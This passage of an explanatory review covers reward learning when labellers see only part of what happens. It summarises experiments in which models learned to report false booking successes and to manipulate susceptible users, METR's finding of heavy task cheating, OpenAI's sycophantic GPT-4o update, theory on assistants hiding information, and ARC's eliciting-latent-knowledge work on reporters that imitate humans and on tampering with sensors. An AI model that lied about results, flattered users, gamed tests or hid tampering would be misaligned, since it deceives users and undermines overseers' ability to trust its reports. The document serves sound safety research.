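| Political questions | 12,800 | Nothing said or done in the conversation | To agree with even extreme views |

In the booking setting, the model's booking tool always returns an error. The user sees the conversation but not the tool, and tends to give a bad rating if the model mentions the error. In training, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, suggest that the trip might not be a good idea, or carry on as if it hadn't tried to book yet.

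The user can't tell that the report is false, because a message confirming a flight looks the same whether or not the flight is booked. The report also fits the idea of deceptive inflation, since the user gives a higher rating when she wrongly believes she has a trip booked.

However, the setting strongly favoured lying. The tool never worked, so an honest model could not earn a good rating for a booking. The user was also very unlikely to detect a lie, because the conversation lasted only two turns and ended before the user would have gone to the airport. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to cover up a failure, but not that it would stop trying to make real bookings if most of them succeeded.

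Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the constant errors are unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and make no claim about how common it would be. Their evidence that it can emerge is fairly convincing. The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training, even though it explored only through random variation in its replies and its earlier safety training discouraged such behaviour. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A model trained only in the advice setting also consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tested it in the booking setting, so misleading users carried over to a new task.

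In the therapy-style conversations, for example, a user who struggles with gambling asks for encouragement to keep gambling and gives a good rating to a model that provides it. She sees everything the model says, and an independent reader would immediately recognise the reply as harmful. The model is exploiting her wish for approval, so this is persuasion or flattery rather than partial observability.

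Most people would presumably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who do. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from background notes about their character and encourage harmful behaviour only when talking to them. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only clue was a favourite colour, and the model learned to use that too. When both kinds of user started with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

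Williams and colleagues point out that partial observability affects all users equally, while personal weaknesses vary between users. A company that compares how different users rate similar replies might therefore discover flattery, but not false claims about bookings.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, they showed it the failed tool call and told it explicitly that hiding errors from the user counts as deception. The trained model stopped claiming false successes but learned to talk users out of booking instead, and GPT-4o-mini often failed to remove these conversations. It had the information that the user lacked, so these failures were due to poor judgement rather than partial observability.

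Standard tests missed most of the damage. Scores on two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language often changed little after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. One would expect this if a model misbehaves only in situations that the tests don't contain.

It is unclear whether these models planned around what the user could or could not see. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained on therapy-style conversations to write out its reasoning. The model nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to manipulate her for her own benefit. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. Simple reinforcement would also produce this behaviour without any planning.

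The study's main weakness is its simulated users. A small language model playing a customer may reward behavior that no real customer would, and the researchers describe their advice setting as unrealistic because the risky choice always turns out well for the user. This weakness matters least for the booking result, which requires only that people prefer to hear that their booking succeeded and cannot check immediately.

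### An automated score that cheating can change

Programs now grade much of the work that language models do, especially in coding. A program can check every output, but only for what its designers thought to include. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this limit when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR tested GPT-5.6 on over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated, by breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it, at a higher rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software.

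The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted them as failures, which is its normal practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. R&D World reports that METR also tried discarding the attempts, which removed the data for several of the longest tasks. That gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of what the model can do.

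The lowest figure may still be too high, because METR would have counted any cheating it missed as a success. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw written reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account.

These results are about faulty tests more than blind spots. A loophole lets a model pass a test without doing the task, and the test's designers can often close it once they know about it. METR was measuring a finished model, not training one, so its results don't explain how GPT-5.6 Sol came to cheat so often. They do show how poorly a score can reflect the work it is supposed to measure. If a developer had used the same tasks for training and counted every pass as a success, the training would have rewarded the cheating.

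### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case from a widely used product is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

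In its first explanation of the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Simon Willison found this explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller account that followed a few days later (Willison, 2025). In that account, OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also said that its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

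Users could read every word of these replies, so most of the failure was flattery. Williams and colleagues had found something similar with simulated users the year before. But users also could not see, when they pressed the button, what would happen if they followed the advice. Someone who receives warm support for an impulsive decision may rate the reply highly that evening and regret the decision a month later. The rating records only the first reaction, so good and bad advice can get the same thumbs-up.

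OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar limitation. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but their instructions were to focus on tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to some users while others kept the old one. Users liked the new version, which persuaded the company to release it. These tests relied on much the same kind of judgement as the thumbs-up ratings, so they were poorly suited to revealing what the ratings had missed.

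The case is strong evidence that training on users' approval can make a widely used product worse in ways the approval doesn't show. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because the explanation is OpenAI's own and the update combined several changes. OpenAI responded by revising its training methods and the standing instructions it gives the model, and by adding safeguards for honesty.

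## What changes when the limits of the labeller's view are known

In the experiments with language models, training treated every rating as a judgement of what the model had actually done. A developer who knows that the labeller sees only part of the state could interpret her ratings more carefully. The labeller could also allow for what she can't see, if she understands how the policy behaves. Even an assistant that already wants what its user wants will sometimes hide things if it can affect what the user sees.

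### A labeller who knows the policy

A labeller who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about its environment is right on average, as Lang and colleagues note, so the policy's average observed return, J_obs, equals its average true return, J. To see why, let P(o) be the probability that the policy produces the observations o, and let B(s | o) be her belief in the state sequence s after seeing o. If her belief is correct for this policy, P(o) × B(s | o) is the probability that s and o occur together. Adding this up over all observations gives P(s), the probability of s itself. Therefore

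J_obs = Σₒ P(o) Σₛ B(s | o) G(s) = Σₛ P(s) G(s) = J

Knowing the limits of the labeller's view helps training less than one might expect. Suppose a robot that tries to tidy a room succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise leaves visible mess, while hiding the mess always makes the room look tidy. A tidy room is worth 1 point and any other room is worth 0. If the robot tries to tidy 900 rooms and hides the mess in 100 more, then 730 rooms look tidy and 630 of them are tidy. A labeller who knows the policy values each tidy-looking photograph at 630/730, or about 0.86, so her total of 630 points is correct.

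A reward model fitted to her labels then gives 0.86 to a tidy-looking photograph and 0 to a messy one. Hiding the mess earns 0.86 every time, while trying to tidy earns 0.7 × 0.86, or about 0.60, on average, so training makes the robot hide mess more often. When it hides the mess in half of the rooms, she lowers the value of a tidy-looking photograph to 0.41, but hiding still earns more than tidying (0.41 against 0.29). Her judgements are correct on average in every round, yet the value reaches 0 only when the robot has stopped tidying altogether.

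Her belief is correct for the policy that produced the photographs, but training then changes the policy while keeping the scores fixed. She could avoid this problem by scoring whole policies, giving 0.7 to a robot that always tries to tidy and 0 to one that always hides the mess. But she would have to know the policies so well that she wouldn't need the photographs.

A person doesn't need to know the assistant's exact policy to have calibrated beliefs. Emmons and colleagues point out that she can start from a prior, a set of probabilities for the policies the assistant might have, and update it as observations come in. Her beliefs are then calibrated if the prior was. The proof for a known policy treats the assistant as part of the environment, so its choices become one more random process to reason about.

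With a prior like this, the labeller can learn about the robot from ordinary photographs. Suppose 5% of robots always hide the mess and 95% always try to tidy, with the same 70% success rate. A robot that hides the mess is certain to produce ten tidy-looking photographs in a row, but one that tries to tidy does so with a probability of only 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. After seeing ten such photographs, the labeller should be about 65% sure that the robot hides the mess. She still can't tell a tidy room from one with a full cupboard, but the photographs are evidence about the robot because the two kinds produce messy-looking ones at different rates.

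Training also undermines this, because the 5% has to match how often training produces robots that hide mess, and rewarding tidy-looking photographs makes such robots more common. Training may also produce a policy that her prior left out, such as a robot that leaves visible mess in three rooms out of ten and hides it in the rest. That robot's photographs would look just like an honest robot's. She would also need to know how the policy changes, which in RLHF is determined by the training algorithm applied to her own future labels, so she would have to predict the outcome of training.

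### What comparisons reveal to a learner that knows her beliefs

The learner may be better able to make the correction, since it can treat the labeller's choices as evidence about her values without assuming she is right. How much it can learn this way depends on what she sees.

When the labeller sees everything, her comparisons determine the return function up to an added constant, because each choice probability reveals a difference in returns. The rewards of individual states may remain unknown. Suppose every episode goes from state a to state b, with discount factor γ. Adding 1 to the reward of a and −1/γ to the reward of b changes the return by 1 + γ × (−1/γ) = 0, so no comparison can reveal the change. This ambiguity is harmless because rewards affect which policy is best only through returns.

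Under partial observability, a labeller compares the returns she *expects*. Lang and colleagues represent her beliefs as a matrix **B**, with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each sequence of states. Here is a small example for a labeller who sees a single photograph of the finished room.

| | Tidy | Hidden mess | Visible mess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy-looking photograph | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
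| Messy-looking photograph | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying **B** by a list of returns gives the return she expects from each photograph. If the three outcomes are worth (1, 0, 0), she expects 0.9 from the tidy-looking photograph and 0 from the messy one.

The *kernel* of **B**, written ker **B**, contains every change to the returns that leaves all the labeller's expectations unchanged. Here it consists of the multiples of (1, −9, 0), because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. Subtracting (1, −9, 0) from the true returns gives (0, 9, 0). A labeller with those values would think a tidy room worthless and a full cupboard worth 9 points, but she would still expect 0.9 from the tidy-looking photograph and make the same choices as the real labeller. A learner that settled on (0, 9, 0) would train the robot to hide mess, even though it had modelled the real labeller's beliefs perfectly.

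Not every change in the kernel is a real possibility, however, because returns have a structure of their own. Let **Γ** be the operation that turns a reward for each state into a return for each sequence, by adding up the discounted rewards along the way. The *image* of **Γ**, written im **Γ**, contains every return function that some choice of state rewards can produce. The ambiguity theorem states that another return function G̃ fits all the labeller's choices exactly when

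G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**

where c is a constant. Lang and colleagues call the set ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the return function as fully as they would under full observation.

The proof is short. Two return functions lead to the same choices only if all the differences in expected return are the same, so the expected returns can differ only by a constant. **B** maps a constant to itself, since each row of beliefs adds up to 1. After subtracting this constant, the difference between the two return functions lies in ker **B**. It also lies in im **Γ** because both functions come from state rewards.

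In the single-photograph example, each sequence has only one state, so **Γ** rules nothing out. A second photograph, taken while the robot is working, can change this. Suppose it shows either an ordinary scene or the robot at the cupboard with its arms full. After an ordinary scene, the room may end up tidy, or it may have hidden or visible mess. After the cupboard scene, it always has hidden or visible mess.

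After an ordinary scene, the labeller still can't tell a tidy room from hidden mess, and still thinks the tidy room is 90% likely. The kernel therefore contains the same kind of change as before, which adds 1 to the return of the tidy sequence and subtracts 9 from the return of the hidden-mess sequence. But no set of state rewards can produce this change. Lowering the reward for hidden mess by 9 would also lower the return when she saw the robot at the cupboard, and her choices in those cases already show what hidden mess is worth to her. Raising the reward for the cupboard scene to compensate would change the return when the robot goes to the cupboard but leaves the mess visible. The ambiguity is therefore zero, and the learner can work out that a tidy room is worth 1 and hidden mess 0.

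The learner infers how bad the labeller considers hidden mess from the cases where she could recognise it, then applies that value to the cases where she couldn't. This method assumes that a return is a sum of fixed state rewards. If she minded hidden mess more when nobody had shown her where it went, the calculation would give the wrong answer.

A blind spot also differs from a noisy view here. If observations are deterministic and two sequences look the same, **B** has fewer rows than columns, so its kernel always contains nonzero vectors and only the structure of returns can remove the ambiguity. Suppose instead that a sensor reports whether the cupboard is full but is wrong 10% of the time at random, and full and empty cupboards are equally common. The rows of **B** are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the kernel contains only zero. With returns of 1 and 0, the labeller expects 0.9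 from one reading and 0.1 from the other. The learner divides the difference of 0.8 by 0.9 − 0.1 and recovers the true difference of 1. Lang and colleagues prove this more generally for a labeller who reasons correctly from any prior that rules nothing out, provided that the noise does not erase the distinctions between states.

### Testing the correction

Applying the theorem requires only one small change to how RLHF fits a reward model. Before the algorithm puts the model's returns into the logistic formula, it multiplies them by **B** to get the returns the labeller would expect. Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data this method finds a return function that differs from the true one only by the ambiguity and a constant.

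They tested it on their two software installation examples, giving the learner the exact beliefs of a synthetic labeller. In the table, p_hide is the labeller's belief that a missing message means a hidden failure, and p_default is her belief that it means a quiet success.

| Setting | Standard RLHF learns to | Corrected RLHF learns to | Is the corrected policy the best one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, p_hide = 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | No |
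| CUDA, 10% chance of success, p_hide = 0.9 | Try CUDA with open logging | Stop after the drivers | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, p_default = 0.9 | Skip NumPy | Install with default logging | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, p_default = 0.1 | Log verbosely | Install with default logging | Yes |

Standard RLHF failed in all four settings, and the correction fixed three. The theory predicts success only for NumPy, where the ambiguity is zero for much the same reason as in the example with two photographs. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, and the learner may value success with suppressed errors very highly. Lang and colleagues attribute the one good result for CUDA to luck. The table is best read as two successes that the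 theory explains and two cases that could have succeeded or failed.

The repaired policies look worse to the labeller than the policies they replace. In the last row, she would give default logging an average of 0.75 and verbose logging 2.5, although their true returns are 3.0 and 2.5. Because the correction overrides her impression of the results, a developer who checked the new agent by asking whether she preferred it to the old one would conclude that the correction had failed.

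When several return functions fit the labeller's choices, correcting for her beliefs can produce a worse policy than ignoring them. Lang and colleagues construct a case where some of these return functions lead to worse policies than the one standard RLHF would have picked. They suggest looking for cautious learning methods for such ambiguity, but they don't offer one.

### When the learner's model of her beliefs is slightly wrong

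No developer will know **B** exactly. Beliefs differ from person to person, and the choices used to learn a labeller's values can't also reveal her beliefs without further assumptions. Lang and colleagues cite Mindermann and Armstrong on this problem. For example, if she values a tidy-looking photograph at 0.9, she may be 90% sure of a tidy room that is worth 1 to her, or 45% sure of one that is worth 2. The developer has to learn her beliefs some other way, perhaps by asking her how often she thinks such rooms are really tidy.

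The robustness theorem limits the damage from small mistakes. Assume that the ambiguity is zero and that the learner's version of **B** is off by at most ρ, for a sufficiently small ρ. The error in the inferred return function is then at most

ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

where ‖G‖ is the overall size of the true returns and Q depends on **B**. This also limits how much true return the resulting policy can lose. Halving the error in the beliefs halves the bound, but Q can be very large when **B** comes close to losing a distinction the learner needs.

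Suppose the cupboard sensor is right 90% of the time and the labeller knows this, but the learner thinks she believes it is right 85% of the time. The difference in her expectations is 0.8, which the learner divides by 0.7 to get a difference in value of 1.14 instead of 1, a modest error. Now suppose the sensor is right only 55% of the time, so the difference in her expectations is just 0.1. If the learner assumes 52%, it divides 0.1 by 0.04 and gets 2.5. If it assumes 48%, it gets −2.5 and concludes that she prefers the cupboard full. The theorem is therefore most reassuring when the labeller can already see fairly well.

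In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Patrick Forré relax the requirement for an exact belief model. The model only needs to be flexible enough to cover the labeller's real beliefs, and they propose building it with large pretrained models.

### An assistant that shares the user's goals

Lang and colleagues study a system that pursues whatever reward it has learned, while Emmons and colleagues ask what a perfectly well-meaning assistant would do. They use an *assistance game*, in which a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward but only the human knows what it depends on. Each may see things the other doesn't. The human also acts on what she sees instead of only rating it, so keeping her informed can benefit both.

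In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user must decide whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has succeeded and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, even though RLHF could teach it to hide them.

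To test whether such an assistant would ever hide anything, Emmons and colleagues define *observation interference*. An action interferes with the user's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given her a strictly more informative observation, in Blackwell's sense, whatever she did herself. Requiring the same effect on the world excludes cases where the assistant has to choose between informing her and getting something done.

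They prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with the user's observations if she responds optimally, because she can ignore the extra detail in a richer observation and do anything she could have done with a poorer one. When the assistant knows something she doesn't, or when she responds less than optimally, it can have three reasons to interfere.

**Conveying private information.** A user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. The assistant knows which of them don't work with her other software, but it can influence her only by removing versions from the list. She then picks a version from the list and gets 1 point if it works. If four versions are available and one works, the full list gives her a 25% chance of picking it. Removing the other three raises this to 100%. Removing a version counts as interference, because she could have produced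 the shorter list from the full one, but every optimal solution of this game requires it.

This incentive remains even when the user acts optimally, but it goes away if the assistant can send her messages, because the assistant can then leave the list alone and tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues caution that their proof assumes that sending messages carries no penalty and that the user reliably understands them.

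Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf is safe. The operator below can't see this, but she knows that 30% of such grabs are hazardous. A safe grab is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so the average is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. The robot can ask her to check the plan, which subtracts 100 from the payoff. If she doesn't treat the request as evidence of danger, she relies on the average and lets the robot go ahead. The robot predicts this, so it grabs the item without asking even when the shelf is unsafe, and the shelf collapses.

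If the operator and the robot both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it when it asked. Asking would then be worth 96 per proposal on average, even if the robot saw only a 50% chance that her priorities would lead her to step in. Tong finds that repeated rounds can close the gap, as the operator learns from what happens or comes to recognise a request as a warning, though some of that learning may come from accidents.

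In the second example, an assistant can learn what a user wants by misrepresenting one of her options. The user is picking one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand of the ordinary processor. Later, the assistant will have to choose between the two kinds for her, with 10 points at stake. If both computers available now have ordinary processors, her choice shows only which brand she prefers. The assistant can make one of them look like a graphics machine, so that her choice shows which kind she prefers. She loses at most 1 point now as a result, whereas if the assistant had to guess later, she would lose 5 points on average if both preferences were equally likely.

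An optimal user would make interference unnecessary, because she could use her choice as a code, taking the first computer if she prefers graphics machines and the second if she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, since she and the assistant would have to agree on the code and she would have to ignore which computer she wanted. A channel from the user to the assistant is a more natural solution, because she can state her preference. Messages from the assistant don't help if she can't reply. With channels in both directions, an optimal solution without interference always exists, even for a user who takes what she sees at face value and always picks what she likes best at the moment.

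**Making a decision easier.** In the third example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. She chooses by the logistic rule with β = 1, so she makes more mistakes when the difference in value is smaller.

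With the manual, she picks the better setting 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average of 3.86. With the summary, she always expects the better setting to be worth 4, so she picks it 98% of the time and averages 3.93. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual. A communication channel wouldn't change this, because neither has private information. A user who always chose the better setting, however, would do equally well with either document.

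This is the least convincing of the three incentives. The length of the manual plays no part in the calculation, although Emmons and colleagues attribute the result to a long manual being easier to misread. The summary helps only because it stops her from learning when the stakes are low. The result also depends on β. At β = 0.5, the manual is better, with an average of 3.71 against 3.52. Emmons and colleagues also prove that more information is never worse when choices are close enough to random. The model isn't evidence that someone who finds a manual hard to read does better with a summary, though that may well be true in practice.

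### How much to hide

Hiding information to convey other information has a downside, which Emmons and colleagues measured in a simulated choice between five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The user can see the first number for each product, and the assistant can see the second for some or all of them. The assistant can hide products from the user, who then picks from the rest, usually preferring a high first number.

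When the assistant knew none of the second numbers, each product it hid made the result worse. Hiding products became more useful as the assistant knew more of these numbers. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products and in effect choosing for her.

When the assistant knows all five second numbers and the user always picks the highest first number she can see, they average 1.33 if the assistant hides nothing, because its knowledge goes unused. They average 1.42 if it hides the two or three products with the lowest second numbers. If it hides four, the average falls back to 1.33, because the user has only one product left to pick and her knowledge of the first numbers goes unused.

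### Why hiding need not deceive

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. Suppose each version of CUDA is available half the time, and the assistant randomly removes one in five of the available versions from the list. A missing version is then available with probability 0.1/0.6, or one in six. A user who knows the policy will assign it that probability, so she is less certain than she would be with the full list but has no false belief. A user who takes the list at face value will conclude that every missing version is unavailable, and will be wrong one time in six.

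A user who knows the assistant's policy can learn from what it removes. If she knows that it removes exactly the versions that won't work, she can tell from the shorter list which ones will work, but she couldn't tell from the full list. However, she no longer learns which incompatible versions are available, so neither list is strictly more informative. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, by comparing what a user who knows the policy could learn with what she could learn from another policy that has the same effects. Under this definition, there is always an optimal pair of policies for the assistant and user without interference. The assistant may have to hide individual facts, but if the user responds optimally, it never has to leave her with less information overall.

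This does little to help a user who doesn't know the assistant's policy. An assistant that removes incompatible versions and one that removes versions to avoid installing them may show her the same list. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could disclose when they have withheld something and let the user override that decision.

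## Training a model to report what the labeller cannot see

Many of the failures described so far would be easier to deal with if the labeller could ask the system about the part of the state she can't see and trust its answer. But a system learns to answer questions from people's judgements of its answers, and people can't judge answers about what they can't see. The same problem arises in training models to confess their own misbehaviour.

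The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its calculations but leaves out of its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem using the example of a vault that contains a diamond.

### The vault and its two reporters

The vault has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. People can't work out how to use the devices together, so an AI system operates them. The system uses a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video this second model rates highly.

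Some action sequences lead to a video of a safe diamond because someone has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. A labeller who sees only the video will approve of these too. But the predictor must normally represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". If the reporter truthfully answers "no", the labeller can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

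The obvious way to train a reporter is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, and to have them label the answers. The weak AI may try to tamper with the camera, but only clumsily. The hope is that the reporter will go on answering truthfully when a stronger AI does things that people can't follow. However, two very different reporters would pass this training:

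- The *direct translator* answers with what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video, works out what a labeller would believe after watching it, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Labeller's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody disturbs the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
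| A robber takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A robber hides the theft behind a screen, which rips | No | No | No | No |
| A robber hides the theft perfectly | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first three rows the labeller is right and both reporters give her answer, so the two have the same error on the training data and the labels can't favour either. They differ only in the last row, the case the reporter was meant for. If cases like that get into the training data, the labels favour the human simulator, just as labels on rooms with hidden mess favour the rule "the room looks tidy".

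Christiano and colleagues mostly set such labelling errors aside, because the problem is hard enough without them. They also simplify by treating both the predictor and the labeller as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The labeller's network might have one variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Direct translation would then mean searching the points for the diamond and converting the result into "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, calls learning such a mapping the core difficulty. Real models are much messier than Bayes nets, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would make an honest reporter easier to train.

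### Labels from someone who knows more

One way to break the tie is to get correct labels for cases that would fool the labeller. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then label the result herself.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the operator's label wrong, but the direct translator gets it right.

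The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a better observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would match every label the operator could produce, but it would miss tampering that relies on something no person understands, such as a fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt the camera's memory.

AI assistants could teach people more about transistors, which would make the operator's labels correct in more cases. To make them correct in every case, the assistants would have to teach people everything relevant that the predictor has learned, which might take far more computation than training the predictor did. Christiano and colleagues compare AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain to people why each protein folds as it does. The second system could well take much more computation to train.

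### Held-out sensors

Developers can also improve the labels by installing a second set of sensors. The predictor doesn't forecast their readings, but the labeller sees them before she answers. A microphone might pick up a theft that the camera missed.

Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replies that training might just produce a better human simulator, which predicts all the sensor readings and then what a person would conclude from them. This would require information about the extra sensors, but the model might detect them on camera or infer their positions from what the developers have done before. If it is uncertain whether a sensor exists, it could assume, to be safe, that the labeller will see that sensor's reading.

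*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* (2022), a post on the Alignment Forum, defends a different use of held-out sensors, one without a reporter. The predictor forecasts the readings of both the held-out sensors and the other sensors, but the planner, the part of the system that chooses actions, is scored only on the other sensors. Fooling the held-out sensors therefore doesn't improve the planner's score, and the planner won't do it if doing so takes any effort that it could use elsewhere. Developers can then look for tampering by checking whether the two forecasts agree.

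Readers of the post pointed out two weaknesses in the check. A screen put up to fool one camera may also fool a held-out camera beside it, even if the system had no incentive to fool both. The check also becomes less reliable with use, because developers who change the design whenever the forecasts disagree are selecting for systems whose tampering the second set doesn't catch. One reader thought agreement between the forecasts would still be useful evidence for several rounds, though weaker each time. Another preferred to treat the check as a last line of defence that should never be triggered.

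A thief from outside is harder to deal with than the planner, because he has a reason to fool every sensor. If he doesn't know about a tiny flaw in the diamond, his screen will show a diamond without it, and images from before the theft will reveal the difference. If he has the real diamond to copy from, all the readings may be identical whether or not he steals it. According to the post, the predictor might then never calculate whether the theft takes place, since it can forecast the readings without doing so. In that case, it would have no latent knowledge of the theft for a reporter to report.

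Developers might also respond to a suspicious state by running a new experiment, perhaps one designed by another AI. But the experiment could itself tamper with the sensors and produce evidence of tampering where there had been none. The length of the experiment doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases, even though one might expect exposing existing tampering to take fewer steps than creating it. In ARC's counterexample, tampering takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out and N steps to expose. After 200 steps of tampering, exposure takes 10 steps. After 2,100, it takes 200, while faking the evidence from scratch takes little more than 100, so the most thoroughly falsified state would look the least suspicious.

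### Rewarding answers that vary

If both reporters match all the labels, developers could choose between them by some other feature. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for ideas of this kind and others. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that ARC mainly wanted proposals that look at a model's internal structure, because it suspected that better data alone would not be enough.

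Several entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. Two cases can have identical videos even though the diamond is in place in the first and a fake is there in the second. The human simulator depends only on the video, so it has to answer "yes" in both cases, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. Rewarding variation would therefore seem to favour the direct translator.

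Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes a reporter that defeats this by using the predictor's state as a random seed. It works out how likely a labeller would think a theft is, then reports a theft at random with that probability. For example, if a labeller watching a normal-looking video would give a 10% chance that the diamond is gone, the reporter reports it missing for an arbitrary tenth of the predictor's states. If the diamond really is gone in 10% of these cases, the answers vary exactly as much as truthful ones would. But the reporter exposes only one theft in ten and raises a false alarm in one of every ten cases where the diamond is safe.

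A more elaborate version rewards answers that are useful to another AI, for instance in guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be much less useful than true ones. But the reporter could pass information to the other AI in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Entrants found ways to restrict these codes, for example by allowing only a few answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC awarded prizes to such entries because defeating them required the further pessimistic assumption that a reporter could easily hide a code in a plausible story.

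A third approach in ARC's original report uses the order of the predictor's calculations. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a screen and the screen rips an hour later. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has represented the theft. The human simulator needs a later calculation of whether the labeller will see the rip. A penalty for reading later calculations should therefore favour the direct translator.

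This fails if the robber disables the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is disabled, the labeller will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is not yet settled. A reporter therefore gets a lower penalty if it says "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that the labeller will think so.

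The contest attracted 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but nobody received the $50,000 it had offered for the best kind of entry. A prize meant that ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat the proposal, not that the proposal would work.

### Whether the standard is too strict

ARC drops a strategy once someone describes one consistent situation in which it would fail, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues present this as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for such a situation. In the contest, the breaker could assume all at once that translating the predictor's model is as complicated as necessary, that simulating a person is comparatively easy, and that after some kinds of tampering no experiment will ever reveal the truth.

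A failure found by the breaker counts only if the question is straightforward, the reporter's answer is plainly wrong, and the predictor relied on the right answer to make its forecast. A reporter meets all three conditions if it says "the diamond is in the room" when the predictor based its forecast of the image on a convincing fake.

Christiano and colleagues give two main reasons for this strictness. First, a method that depends on people keeping up with an AI might stop working soon after the AI overtakes them, leaving little time to find another. Second, they think research goes faster this way, because they can reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to test one by experiment. At the time, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

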